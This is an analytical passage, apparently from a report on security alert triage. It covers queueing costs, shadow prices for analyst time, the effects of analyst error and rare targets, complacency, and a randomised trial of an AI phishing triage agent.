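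This formula sets the timing of a review that will happen anyway. In many security centres, analysts never open an alert that they don't open the same day, so the controller still needs the value of information to decide whether to request a review at all.

The evidence for the method is mostly about urgency. One of the researchers rated 200 emails by hand, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates. Horvitz and colleagues used a hand-built model to infer what the user was doing from the calendar, keyboard activity and sounds in the room, but they were still working on how to assess the costs of interruptions themselves. They did not measure whether anyone worked better with the system.

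Wilkins, Lee and Berry (*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, 2011) built programs that help people supervise teams of soldiers and robots. They distinguish the value of information from the *value of an alert*, which is the benefit of drawing someone's attention to that information now. Useful news may not deserve an alert if the person is busy with something more important. An alert that contains nothing new can still be worth sending if the person is about to make a decision and may have forgotten a crucial fact.

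Wilkins and colleagues did not try to calculate this value in money. They argue that nobody can list all the options and payoffs in such settings, and that precise figures from an inaccurate model create false confidence. Their programs sort alerts into three or four priority levels, using rules about the team's plan and what the user already knows. In busy periods, a program can hide all but the top level. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. That figure doesn't count any useful alerts the programs withheld, so a program could achieve it by sending hardly any.

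### What an extra alert costs the others

Interrupting an analyst disrupts their current task, and a queue also delays the verdict on every waiting alert. Suppose one analyst clears an average of 5 alerts an hour, and arrivals and review times vary randomly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an alert's arrival to its verdict is 1 ÷ (5 − arrivals per hour) hours.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average time to a verdict | Total delay that one extra alert adds to the others |
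|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| 4.8 | 96% | 5 hours | 120 hours |

To derive the last column, let λ be the number of alerts arriving per hour and μ the number the analyst can clear. The average time to a verdict is 1 ÷ (μ − λ). Multiplying by λ gives the average number of alerts in the system, λ ÷ (μ − λ), a relationship known as Little's law. This is also the number of alert-hours that build up every hour. Differentiating with respect to λ shows that one more alert adds μ ÷ (μ − λ)² hours in total. Of these, the extra alert itself spends 1 ÷ (μ − λ), and the other alerts bear the rest:

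delay to others = λ ÷ (μ − λ)²

When 4.8 alerts arrive an hour, a review of about 12 minutes delays other alerts by 120 hours in total. The queue seldom empties, so hundreds of later alerts wait longer.

If waiting costs $10 an hour for the average alert, as in the interruption example, each extra alert adds $40 to the waiting costs of the others at 4 arrivals an hour, $180 at 4.5 and $1,200 at 4.8. In the worked example, reviewing an alert with a 1% chance of being an attack is worth $85. Having the same analyst review the same alert is therefore worthwhile at 4 arrivals an hour, when the total cost is $52 including $12 in wages, but not at 4.5.

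If ten such analysts share one queue that receives 48 alerts an hour, they are still busy 96% of the time, but the average time to a verdict falls from 5 hours to about 38 minutes. An extra alert adds about 12 hours of combined delay to the others instead of 120.

These figures are based on analysts reviewing alerts in order of arrival. If they review the most urgent first, a minor alert mainly delays other minor alerts, so the controller can apply a smaller penalty for adding it to the queue. However, the minor alert itself will wait longer.

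Real alerts also tend to arrive in bursts, which makes queues worse than this model predicts, but the basic relationships still seem to hold roughly in practice. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examined queues of software flaws awaiting repair and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.83 between the quantities that Little's law relates. Delays had more to do with the state of the queue and whether the responsible team had time than with how sophisticated the priority scores were. The study is observational, and repairing software differs from investigating alerts, but the results suggest that better ranking cannot make up for a shortage of staff time.

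### Setting a price per minute

When a centre has more alerts worth reviewing than its analysts have time to review, reviewing one alert means giving up the value of reviewing others.

Suppose the centre has T minutes of analyst time, and reviewing alert i takes tᵢ minutes and is worth Vᵢ. The aim is to choose the reviews with the highest total value that fit into T minutes. Apart from rounding at the end of the list, the solution is a single price per minute, π. The controller requests a review when

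Vᵢ > π × tᵢ

and sets π just high enough for the chosen reviews to fit. Economists call π a *shadow price*, because nobody pays it but it measures what one more minute would be worth.

In the worked example's queue of 1,000 alerts, a review is worth $346 for each of the 80 alerts at 10%, $85 for each of the 300 at 1%, $4 for each of the 600 at 0.1%, and nothing for the 20 at 40%. Each review takes 12 minutes, and the price of an analyst's attention depends on how many hours the centre has.

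| Analyst hours | Reviews | Next alert in line | Value of reviewing it | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 10% | $346 | $29 |
| 40 | 200 | 1% | $85 | $7 |
| 80 | 400 | 0.1% | $4 | $0.33 |

The wage is $1 a minute in every row. With 40 hours available, a controller that used the wage as the price of analysts' time would request 380 reviews, almost twice as many as the analysts could do. With 80 hours, it would leave enough time for 20 more reviews, which is sensible if the analysts have other work worth the wage. The wage is the right guide to how many hours to buy. At $60 an hour, this centre should pay for 76 hours, enough for the 380 reviews worth more than $12 each.

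A price per minute also accounts for differences in review time. Suppose one of the alerts at 10% would take an hour to investigate. The review is still worth $346, but at 40 hours of capacity, the analyst could use that hour to review five alerts at 1%, which are together worth $425. The controller should therefore contain the machine without a review. A list ranked by risk, or even by value of information, would put the long investigation first.

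A centre can find the shadow price π by replaying recent alerts and raising π until the reviews fit the analysts' available hours. It should do this separately for nights and weekends if staffing differs. It should not add the full delay cost from the queueing example to this price, because that would count the same lost minutes twice. The delay cost applies when every alert will eventually be reviewed, and the shadow price applies when alerts compete for a fixed number of reviews.

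The table uses every available minute, which would be a mistake for alerts that need a prompt answer. If alerts arrive at random and take up all of an analyst's time, the queue grows without limit. A 2018 model of an army-style security centre, quoted in *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), assumes that analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection rules. They clear alerts slightly faster than new ones arrive. A verdict takes an hour on average, and there are 1,175 alerts in the queue. When a backlog builds up, the manager can move the analysts' other 20% to alerts.

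An analyst who clears 5 alerts an hour at 80% effort could clear 6.25 at full effort. If 4.8 alerts arrive an hour, using that reserve would cut the average time to clear an alert, including its wait, from 5 hours to about 40 minutes. But an analyst who never has time to write detection rules will probably face more false alerts later, and neither the wage nor today's queue reflects them.

Several papers by Ankit Shah, Rajesh Ganesan and their co-workers, who also developed that model, treat analyst time as the scarce resource. *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Selection of Alerts for Investigation* (2019) starts from the gap between the hours alerts require and the hours analysts have. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (2019) adds that the quality of analysis depends on the team's mix of expertise, which the budget has to cover.

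*An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2020) works out how a centre could hire analysts by the hour to meet all its clients' contracts at the lowest total cost. Each contract sets a deadline for a batch of alerts and a maximum share of missed attacks. Faster and more accurate analysts generally charge more. Analysts give a discount of 10% for more than four hours' work and 15% for eight hours or more.

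Finding the exact optimum can take hours or days of computing, too long for a centre that assigns new work every hour. Shah and colleagues therefore split the problem into two steps. Their program first calculates how many analysts of each skill level to hire and for how long, then picks the cheapest people available at each level. This takes less than a second on average, and the resulting hiring cost is within 1% of the optimum.

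The model works well for buying a given amount of analysis cheaply, but it assumes that analysts must examine every alert in a batch, so a centre can't use it to decide which reviews to skip. Its measure of quality counts only the attacks that analysts miss, so an analyst who escalated every alert would score perfectly despite being no use to the client.

### When analysts make mistakes

In the value calculation, an analyst is another detector, with a sensitivity and a specificity. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three automated detectors that raise an alert if any of them flags an event. Attacks make up 2% of all events, and the detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of the alerts, and among those they review, they recognise 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless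 events.

| Share of alerts that analysts review | Share of attacks that lead to action | Share of harmless events that lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Moving from minimal to full human review cuts false alarms by a factor of about 18, but the system misses four times as many attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not the best policy for detection.

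That result depends on what happens to the alerts nobody reviews. In the model, the system acts on all of them automatically. An analyst can therefore only call off a response, so any imperfect analyst must lower detection. Many centres instead take no action on unreviewed alerts. With the same figures, detection, measured as the share of attacks that lead to action, would then rise with each review, from 0.106 at 12% review to 0.221 at 25% and 0.885 at full review.

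Even if the system acts automatically, full review can be the better policy. Of every 1,000 events in the model, 20 are attacks, and the detectors raise about 160 alerts. The losses below use the worked example's costs of $10,000 for a missed attack, $500 for a needless containment and $40 for a review.

| | 12% review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 19 | 160 |
| Missed attacks | 0.6 | 2.3 |
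| Needless containments | 123 | 7 |
| Expected loss, including reviews | $68,300 | $32,800 |

Full review more than halves the loss. It would be the worse choice only if a missed attack cost more than about $31,000, or about 60 times as much as a needless containment. Comparing detection alone can't show which choice is better, because the analysts are there to prevent needless containments.

The equations in Aljumaily and colleagues' paper imply that, if every review costs the same, loss is lowest when either none or all of the alerts are reviewed, because both columns of results change in a straight line as the share reviewed increases. This contradicts the paper's claim that the best share lies somewhere in between. A share in between can be best when each extra review costs more than the last, as in a queue, or when the controller chooses which alerts to review.

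The model selects alerts for review at random. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would generally do better, but this is the wrong order if the system acts on every unreviewed alert, because reviewing a very likely attack seldom prevents a needless response and risks calling off a correct one. In that case, analysts should start with the least suspicious of the alerts that would otherwise lead to action.

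The paper's "alert fatigue" index measures the false alarms that lead to action, rather than the false alarms that analysts see. Full review reduces these needless responses from 123 to 7, so the index falls even though analysts open more than eight times as many alerts, most of them false. Analysts in the model are equally accurate at every workload, which Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Testing whether accuracy changes with workload requires experiments on people, which the next section covers.

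Even a well-rested analyst may catch some kinds of fraud more often than others, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those that a fraudster has talked the customer into making. The second kind shows fewer signs of fraud because the real customer authorises the payment from the usual device. *PixSim* also assumes that analysts stop 3% of legitimate payments.

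These figures are assumptions, but the difference is plausible and would affect the trigger. With the worked example's losses and a 1% chance of harm, a review would be worth $70 for a suspected hijacking and $40 for a suspected deception. If a review costs $50, the controller should send only the suspected hijacking to an analyst.

### Measuring what people add to a model

An accurate analyst may still add no useful information to the detector's score. Suppose an analyst glances at the score and calls every alert above 5% malicious. The verdicts could be right most of the time, but the controller already had the score, so asking for them would waste the analyst's time. Another analyst with the same overall accuracy might know which employees are travelling this week, which would help separate real attacks from harmless events with the same score.

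Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, provide a way to measure the difference. Let R(X) be the highest expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve using information X. If M stands for the model's predictions and H for the analyst's decisions, then

value the analyst adds = R(M and H together) − R(M).

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of prediction and decision, and uses Bayes' theorem to choose the best action. Suppose the model rates 100 alerts at 10%, and 10 of them are attacks. Without an analyst, the company contains all 100 machines, at a loss of $450 per alert. The analyst who follows the score calls all 100 malicious, so the loss stays at $450 and the added value is zero. If the analyst who knows the travel plans flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless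 events among these alerts, the added value is $346 per alert.

The method also works in reverse. Replacing the analyst's decisions with the model's predictions shows what a model could add for people working alone. Guo and colleagues also define a version for individual readings of a signal. A security centre could use the same idea to compare types of alert, and might find that analysts add a lot on suspicious logins and very little on known malware.

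To measure this, a centre needs the model's score, the analyst's verdict and the true outcome for the same alerts, including some that the controller would normally settle alone. The outcome must come from a separate source, such as a later forensic investigation. If the centre treats the analyst's verdict as the truth, the analyst will seem to add as much as perfect information would. The centre also needs enough cases of each combination of score, verdict and outcome to estimate how often it occurs, which is difficult when attacks are rare.

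The result is an upper limit on what a centre could gain, because an analyst may have valuable information that the team fails to use, perhaps because the model's score persuades the analyst to drop a well-founded suspicion. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, people improved more with a model that offered more of the information missing from their unaided decisions. This supports using the measure to choose a model, but the experiment did not test using it to decide when to call a person.

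### Flooding the queue with feints

All these calculations ignore the possibility that an attacker will trigger alerts on purpose. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. The attacker sets off many alerts with feints, which require few resources and do little harm, so that operators overlook the alert from the real attack. In one of their examples, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

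The queueing example shows how few feints this can take. If an analyst clears 5 alerts an hour and 4 ordinary alerts arrive each hour, adding 4 feints every 5 hours raises the average time to a verdict from 1 hour to 5. With more than one feint an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

An attacker who understands a value-of-information trigger can still exploit the weakness. In the 1,000-alert queue with 40 analyst hours, the controller reviews all 80 alerts at 10% and 120 of the 300 at 1%. If the attacker adds 120 feints that look like alerts at 10%, they take the reviews that would have gone to alerts at 1%. The controller then dismisses every alert at 1%, including the one from the real attack. Recalibration would eventually lower the scores of alerts that resemble the feints, including any from real attacks.

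RADAMS, a defence proposed by Huang and Zhu, tries to protect the operator's concentration. In their model, each alert that arrives during an inspection adds to the operator's stress. A little stress does no harm, but past a certain point it makes the operator less efficient. This assumption follows the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 experiment on mice. The operator may also abandon an unfinished inspection to look at a new alert. RADAMS therefore makes some of the next few alerts less noticeable, for instance by silencing them or showing them in a pale colour. These alerts stay in the queue for later.

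A simplified version of the model, with operators who always switch to the next noticeable alert, shows the trade-off. Let β be the number of alerts arriving per second and d the seconds needed for an inspection. If RADAMS completely hides the next m alerts, the chance of finishing before another noticeable alert arrives is

e^(−βd) × Σₙ (βd)ⁿ ÷ n!, with n running from 0 to m.

Suppose an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average and each inspection takes 20, so that βd = 2.

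| Alerts hidden during each inspection | Chance of finishing the inspection | Finished inspections per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 41% | 20 |
| 2 | 68% | 23 |
| 3 | 86% | 21 |

Hiding more alerts makes each inspection more likely to finish, but the operator starts fewer of them. In this example, hiding two gives the most finished inspections. (The calculation assumes that the operator can always reach a verdict with enough time.)

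RADAMS is not given these quantities in advance, so it uses reinforcement learning to estimate, from the operator's results, how many alerts to hide after each kind of alert. Huang and Zhu simulated an industrial control system with alerts arriving every 6 to 15 seconds on average. An alert that the operator skipped or failed to resolve cost $300, and identifying a real attack earned $100 or $500, depending on the target. The learned policy reduced the long-run cost by about 16% for three of the four kinds of alert and 20% for the other, compared with hiding nothing.

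In that main test, the learned policy hid three alerts every time, the maximum allowed. So the test doesn't show any benefit from adapting to the kind of alert, and hiding four might have been even better. In other tests, the best number to hide varied with the penalty for an unresolved alert.

RADAMS was weakest against the attack it was designed for, a flood of feints. When a feint cost the attacker a tenth as much as a real attack and feints made up more than 80% of the total, RADAMS did no better than hiding no alerts. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, the attacker did the most harm by using about equal numbers of each, and RADAMS helped. It saved around $200 when the simulated operators were easily overloaded, but only about $50 when they had more capacity.

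The simulations had no human participants, so the results depend on the assumed effect of stress on attention. They varied the rate of attacks and the share of feints, but did not include an attacker who exploits the way RADAMS hides alerts. Such an attacker could send one conspicuous feint, wait for the operator to open it, and launch the real attack while RADAMS hides the next three alerts.

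## Do people handle alerts better when fewer of them are false?

Huang and Zhu programmed the operators in RADAMS to lose efficiency under stress. Step 4 of the case for a trigger relies on a similar assumption, that real analysts will judge better with fewer alerts. Experiments give this some support. People tend to work faster, and often miss fewer real targets, when a larger share of what they examine is real. But a value-of-information trigger doesn't always increase the share of real attacks in the analysts' queue, and it can lower it.

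### A direct test with security alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used impossible-travel alerts from Roden and Layman's set. Fifty-two volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited mostly through computing courses and student mailing lists, acted as junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

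Each volunteer judged 50 alerts. One group's queue had 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, while the other's had 7 real and 43 false (86%). The volunteers practised on five alerts first and could consult a playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. Two extra alerts included instructions to follow, as a check that people were reading. One volunteer failed this check and was excluded, which left groups of 25 and 26. The table gives medians.

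| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (sensitivity) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant. Most of the drop in precision came from the larger share of false alerts in the 86% group's queue. The average scores imply that the 50% group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alerts and the 86% group about 23%, so the people with more false alerts were no worse at recognising them. If the 50% group had worked through the 86% group's queue with its own error rates, it would have escalated between five and six real alerts and 12 false ones, a precision of about 31%.

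The extra time is harder to interpret. The 86% group spent an average of 21.4 seconds per alert, and the 50% group spent 15.6. People may have become slower because so many alerts were false. False alerts may also take longer to settle, since someone has to find the innocent explanation. If a false alert took 24 seconds and a real one took 8, the higher share of false alerts would account for the whole difference. The paper does not compare the times for real and false alerts.

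The experiment was too small to show whether false alerts cause people to miss attacks. Average sensitivity was lower in the 86% group (69% versus 78%), but the difference could be due to chance. That group's queue had only seven real alerts, so each miss lowered a volunteer's sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fatigue. After the task, the groups gave similar ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration. Both groups had the same number of alerts, with different proportions of false ones, and finished within an hour. The paper argues that novices often do first-line triage in practice, so students are reasonable substitutes for working analysts in terms of skill. But their responses are a poor guide to the fatigue of an analyst seven hours into a night shift who has seen the same false alert every day for a year.

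### The cry-wolf effect

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that after many false alarms, people may trust an alarm less and respond to it more slowly or less often. This is the *cry-wolf* effect, which Benton and colleagues hoped to reduce, and it can occur even when people don't ignore every warning.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises the main laboratory findings. When experimenters told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, they responded to roughly that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't check whether an alarm is real. If an alarm is right 75% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, responding every time is correct in 75% of cases, while responding to a random three quarters of the alarms is correct in only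 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). An analyst who used the same strategy when only 2% of alerts were real would ignore 98% of the attacks.

In several of the experiments, people who could check an alarm did so more often if they knew it was unreliable, and the checking slowed them down. People who had too little information to check tended to respond to every alarm or to none. Security analysts can usually look at the logs, so extra false alerts may slow them down before causing them to miss attacks. The slower work of the 86% group is consistent with this, though those volunteers had to work out the detector's reliability for themselves.

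Studies of drivers suggest that the harm from false alarms doesn't grow steadily with their number. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning were slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle, but two false warnings did no more harm than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. If the first few false alarms cause most of the loss of trust, a trigger that cuts the share of alerts that are false from 98% to 97% will not restore much of it.

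*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a rule of thumb that an automated aid can be worse than none when its reliability falls below 70% to 75%. That threshold is hard to apply to security alerts. Axelsson's detector classifies about 99.9% of all events correctly, but only about 2% of its alerts are correct, so whether it meets the threshold depends on which figure counts as reliability.

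### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they can search for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned about this in searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

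*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the most realistic test, which took place in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of radiologists who had agreed to take part. They added them so gradually that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 of these mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer.

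The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False positives rose from 20% at work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. The settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers in the session, so the readers may have been quicker to call a doubtful image suspicious.

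Some of this caution is sensible, because by Bayes' theorem it takes stronger evidence to conclude that a rare event has happened. But people seem to make the adjustment automatically, without considering how much worse a missed cancer is than a second appointment.

The same thing happens with email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. They describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops more attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. This may also explain why the experiment with impossible-travel alerts found no clear effect on misses, since 14% of the alerts in its harder queue were real, which may have been too many for the effect to appear.

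People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Seeing many phishing attacks might therefore do little to help analysts notice an unusual break-in.

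People may miss more targets when targets are rare because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. They did not control whose mind wandered, so the link may not be entirely causal, but it suggests that breaking up long runs of harmless alerts would help people catch the real ones.

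Planting known targets in the queue is a more direct remedy. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback improved detection in the real ones without increasing false positives. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with targets that looked like the planted ones. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

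### What a trigger does to the mix

Removing false alerts makes real attacks a larger share of the queue, so analysts should miss fewer of them. But a value-of-information trigger also removes the alerts most likely to be attacks, because the controller acts on those without sending them to an analyst. The table uses the earlier queue of 1,000 alerts, about 20 of which are real.

| Which alerts analysts review | Reviews | Real attacks among them | Share that are real |
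|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.0% |
| Those at 10% or higher | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Value rule, a miss costs $10,000 | 380 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Value rule, a miss costs $100,000 | 900 | 3.6 | 0.4% |

When a miss costs $10,000, the value rule slightly raises the share of real attacks in the queue of a centre that used to review everything. When a miss costs $100,000, the share falls from 16% to 2.9% at a centre that used to review only the 100 most suspicious alerts. Analysts at the second centre should get worse, because of both the cry-wolf effect and the rare-target effect.

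That could cancel the benefit of the trigger. The earlier calculations kept the analyst's sensitivity at 90% whatever the queue contained. Suppose it stays at 90% when the analyst reviews 100 alerts but falls to 70% in the queue of 380, a drop about as large as the one Evans and colleagues found. The expected loss under the value rule rises from about $40,000 to $62,000, which is worse than the $54,400 under the old habit. The value rule stays ahead only if sensitivity remains above about 77%. (Evans and colleagues compared 1% with 50%, a much wider gap than this one, so the true drop may well be smaller.)

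Planting attacks would also help. Adding 30 to the 380-alert queue would raise the share of alerts that are attacks or look like them from 2.9% to 10%, while adding 8% more work. The centre could also use the planted attacks to measure how many attacks its analysts miss, which it needs for the value calculation.

The harmless alerts that remain are also likely to be harder to judge, because the controller dismisses the easy ones. Suppose analysts never misjudge the easy half of harmless alerts and wrongly flag 2% of the others. Their false-positive rate is 1% on the full queue and 2% once the controller removes the easy half, even though they are just as careful as before. A centre that compared accuracy before and after filtering would wrongly conclude that the trigger had harmed its analysts' judgement. We can't predict from the rare-target studies how people cope with such a queue, because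 those studies change how often targets appear without deliberately removing the easy distractors.

### Complacency

Automation that is usually right creates another problem, which researchers call *complacency*. People check it less than they should and miss its failures. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people supervise an automated monitoring system over four half-hour sessions while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people in both conditions caught failures very efficiently.

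A single failure is easy to overlook too. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people in a flight simulation who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing one failure of the automation than at noticing engine faults under manual control. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

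With a trigger, complacency depends on which alerts analysts still see. If the controller dismisses alerts without showing them to anyone, complacency can't weaken human review because there is none, but the controller's mistakes stay hidden. Complacency is a greater risk in the random audits described earlier, because auditors would review alerts that a usually correct controller has already dismissed, and attacks among them are extremely rare. If auditors miss half of the attacks, finding none in 600 audited alerts shows only that the attack rate is probably below 1%, rather than below 0.5%. Hiding the controller's verdict from auditors and planting some known attacks would make the audit more trustworthy.

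### Microsoft's trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on security professionals. Microsoft, where Bono works, ran the trial on its own product, an AI agent that examines emails employees have reported as possible phishing, gives a verdict and explains it. In normal use, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the ones it classifies as malicious.

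The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, after removing 13 people who had scored below 40%. Each analyst judged 25 emails.

- The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and had no agent.
- The aware group of 56 saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and explanations.
- The blind group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

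The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono invented some mistakes to see how analysts would respond. Each set of 25 contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one harmless email labelled "malicious" and one malicious email labelled "harmless". The aware group knew that "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and "harmless" ones about 95%. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

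The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure by estimating how fast the aware group, who went through all 25 emails in the trial, would have been if they had seen only the flagged ones.

| Malicious emails | Agent's accuracy | Gain in malicious emails found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Perfect | 6.5 times |
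| 12% | 80% precision and sensitivity | 5.0 times |
| 20% | Perfect | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% precision and sensitivity | 3.1 times |

The size of the gain is unsurprising. When 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst opens about 8.5 for each malicious one, and a perfect filter removes the rest. Results from the blind group let Bono estimate that the filter accounts for 83% of the gain in the headline case and the agent's verdicts and explanations for 17%. When people worked through the whole queue, the aware group took about 51 minutes and the control group 57, a difference that could be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

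The headline case also gives the analyst nothing useful to decide. If the agent is always right, every email it passes on is malicious, so a review has zero value in the sense used in earlier sections and can only make things worse. The aware group wrongly cleared 12% of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged.

Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They accepted 54% of the false ones, while the control group, which saw no verdicts, misjudged 48% of the same emails. With one such email per person, the trial can't rule out an increase of 25 percentage points. False "harmless" verdicts had a much clearer effect. The aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, while the control group missed 17% of them. This looks like complacency, although people who had learned that such verdicts were 95% correct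 had good reason to rely on them.

Bono argues that this supports letting the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts mostly agree with it. The next table uses the trial's figures to compare other arrangements by expected loss per set of 25 emails, counting a false positive as a loss of 1 and ignoring the cost of analysts' time.

| Who reviews what | A miss costs 4 | A miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
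| Analysts review everything, without the agent | 10.7 | 24.9 |
| Analysts review everything, with its verdicts | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| Analysts review only flagged emails | 6.5 | 30.1 |
| Analysts review nothing | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Analysts review only cleared emails | 5.5 | 12.9 |

The agent does best alone under the trial's own scoring. But if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false positive, as in the worked example, analysts should review the emails that the agent clears and leave the flagged ones to it, which is the reverse of how the product works. These figures are rough because they rest on two invented mistakes per person and on a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious. Analysts might also do worse if they saw only cleared emails, since just one in 20 would be malicious. Still, the filter that finds the most attacks per minute is not necessarily the trigger with the lowest expected loss.

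The trial measured speed and accuracy, but not fatigue, stress or how accuracy changes over a shift. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* reports an earlier trial of 147 security professionals that recorded how participants felt, but it tested an AI assistant that left the number of alerts unchanged. Microsoft has since extended the phishing agent to some identity and cloud alerts as a preview, according to its *Security Alert Triage Agent*. The results for email may not carry over to those alerts.

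### The untested trigger

None of these experiments compared people working under a value-of-information trigger with people working under another rule. The experimenters chose the mix of targets, or an agent sorted emails by its verdict, and no controller calculated whether a review was worthwhile. None of the experiments varied the number of alerts separately from the share that were false. The University of North Carolina Wilmington experiment kept the number fixed, and Bono's calculation changes both. None tested how people manage the hard alerts when only the easy false ones are removed, and none changed people's alert load over weeks of shifts, long enough for fatigue to build up.

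A security centre could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign analysts to a long or a short queue, with a high or a low share of false alerts, and add a group whose queue came from the trigger. It would plant attacks in every queue so that it could count how many the analysts missed. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20% takes roughly 290 planted attacks per group. A group of ten analysts would reach that number in ten shifts if each analyst received three per shift, though in practice the experiment would take somewhat longer because results from the same analyst tend to be similar. Comparing each analyst's misses in the first and last hours of a shift would show whether a shorter queue reduces the decline that Ndichu and colleagues count as fatigue.

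## Have triage systems in use reduced alert load and fatigue?

At least one triage system in daily use has reduced how many alerts analysts see. At the security company Sophos, a program closed 61% of alerts over six months before they reached an analyst. It is much less clear whether such systems reduce analysts' hours or fatigue, because published studies mostly count alerts and errors.

The number of alerts shown, hours worked, attacks missed and fatigue can all change separately. If a program closes 61% of alerts, but those would have taken an analyst two minutes each and the rest take eight, the analysts save only 28% of their time. If the centre then fills that time with other alerts, they may be just as tired as before.

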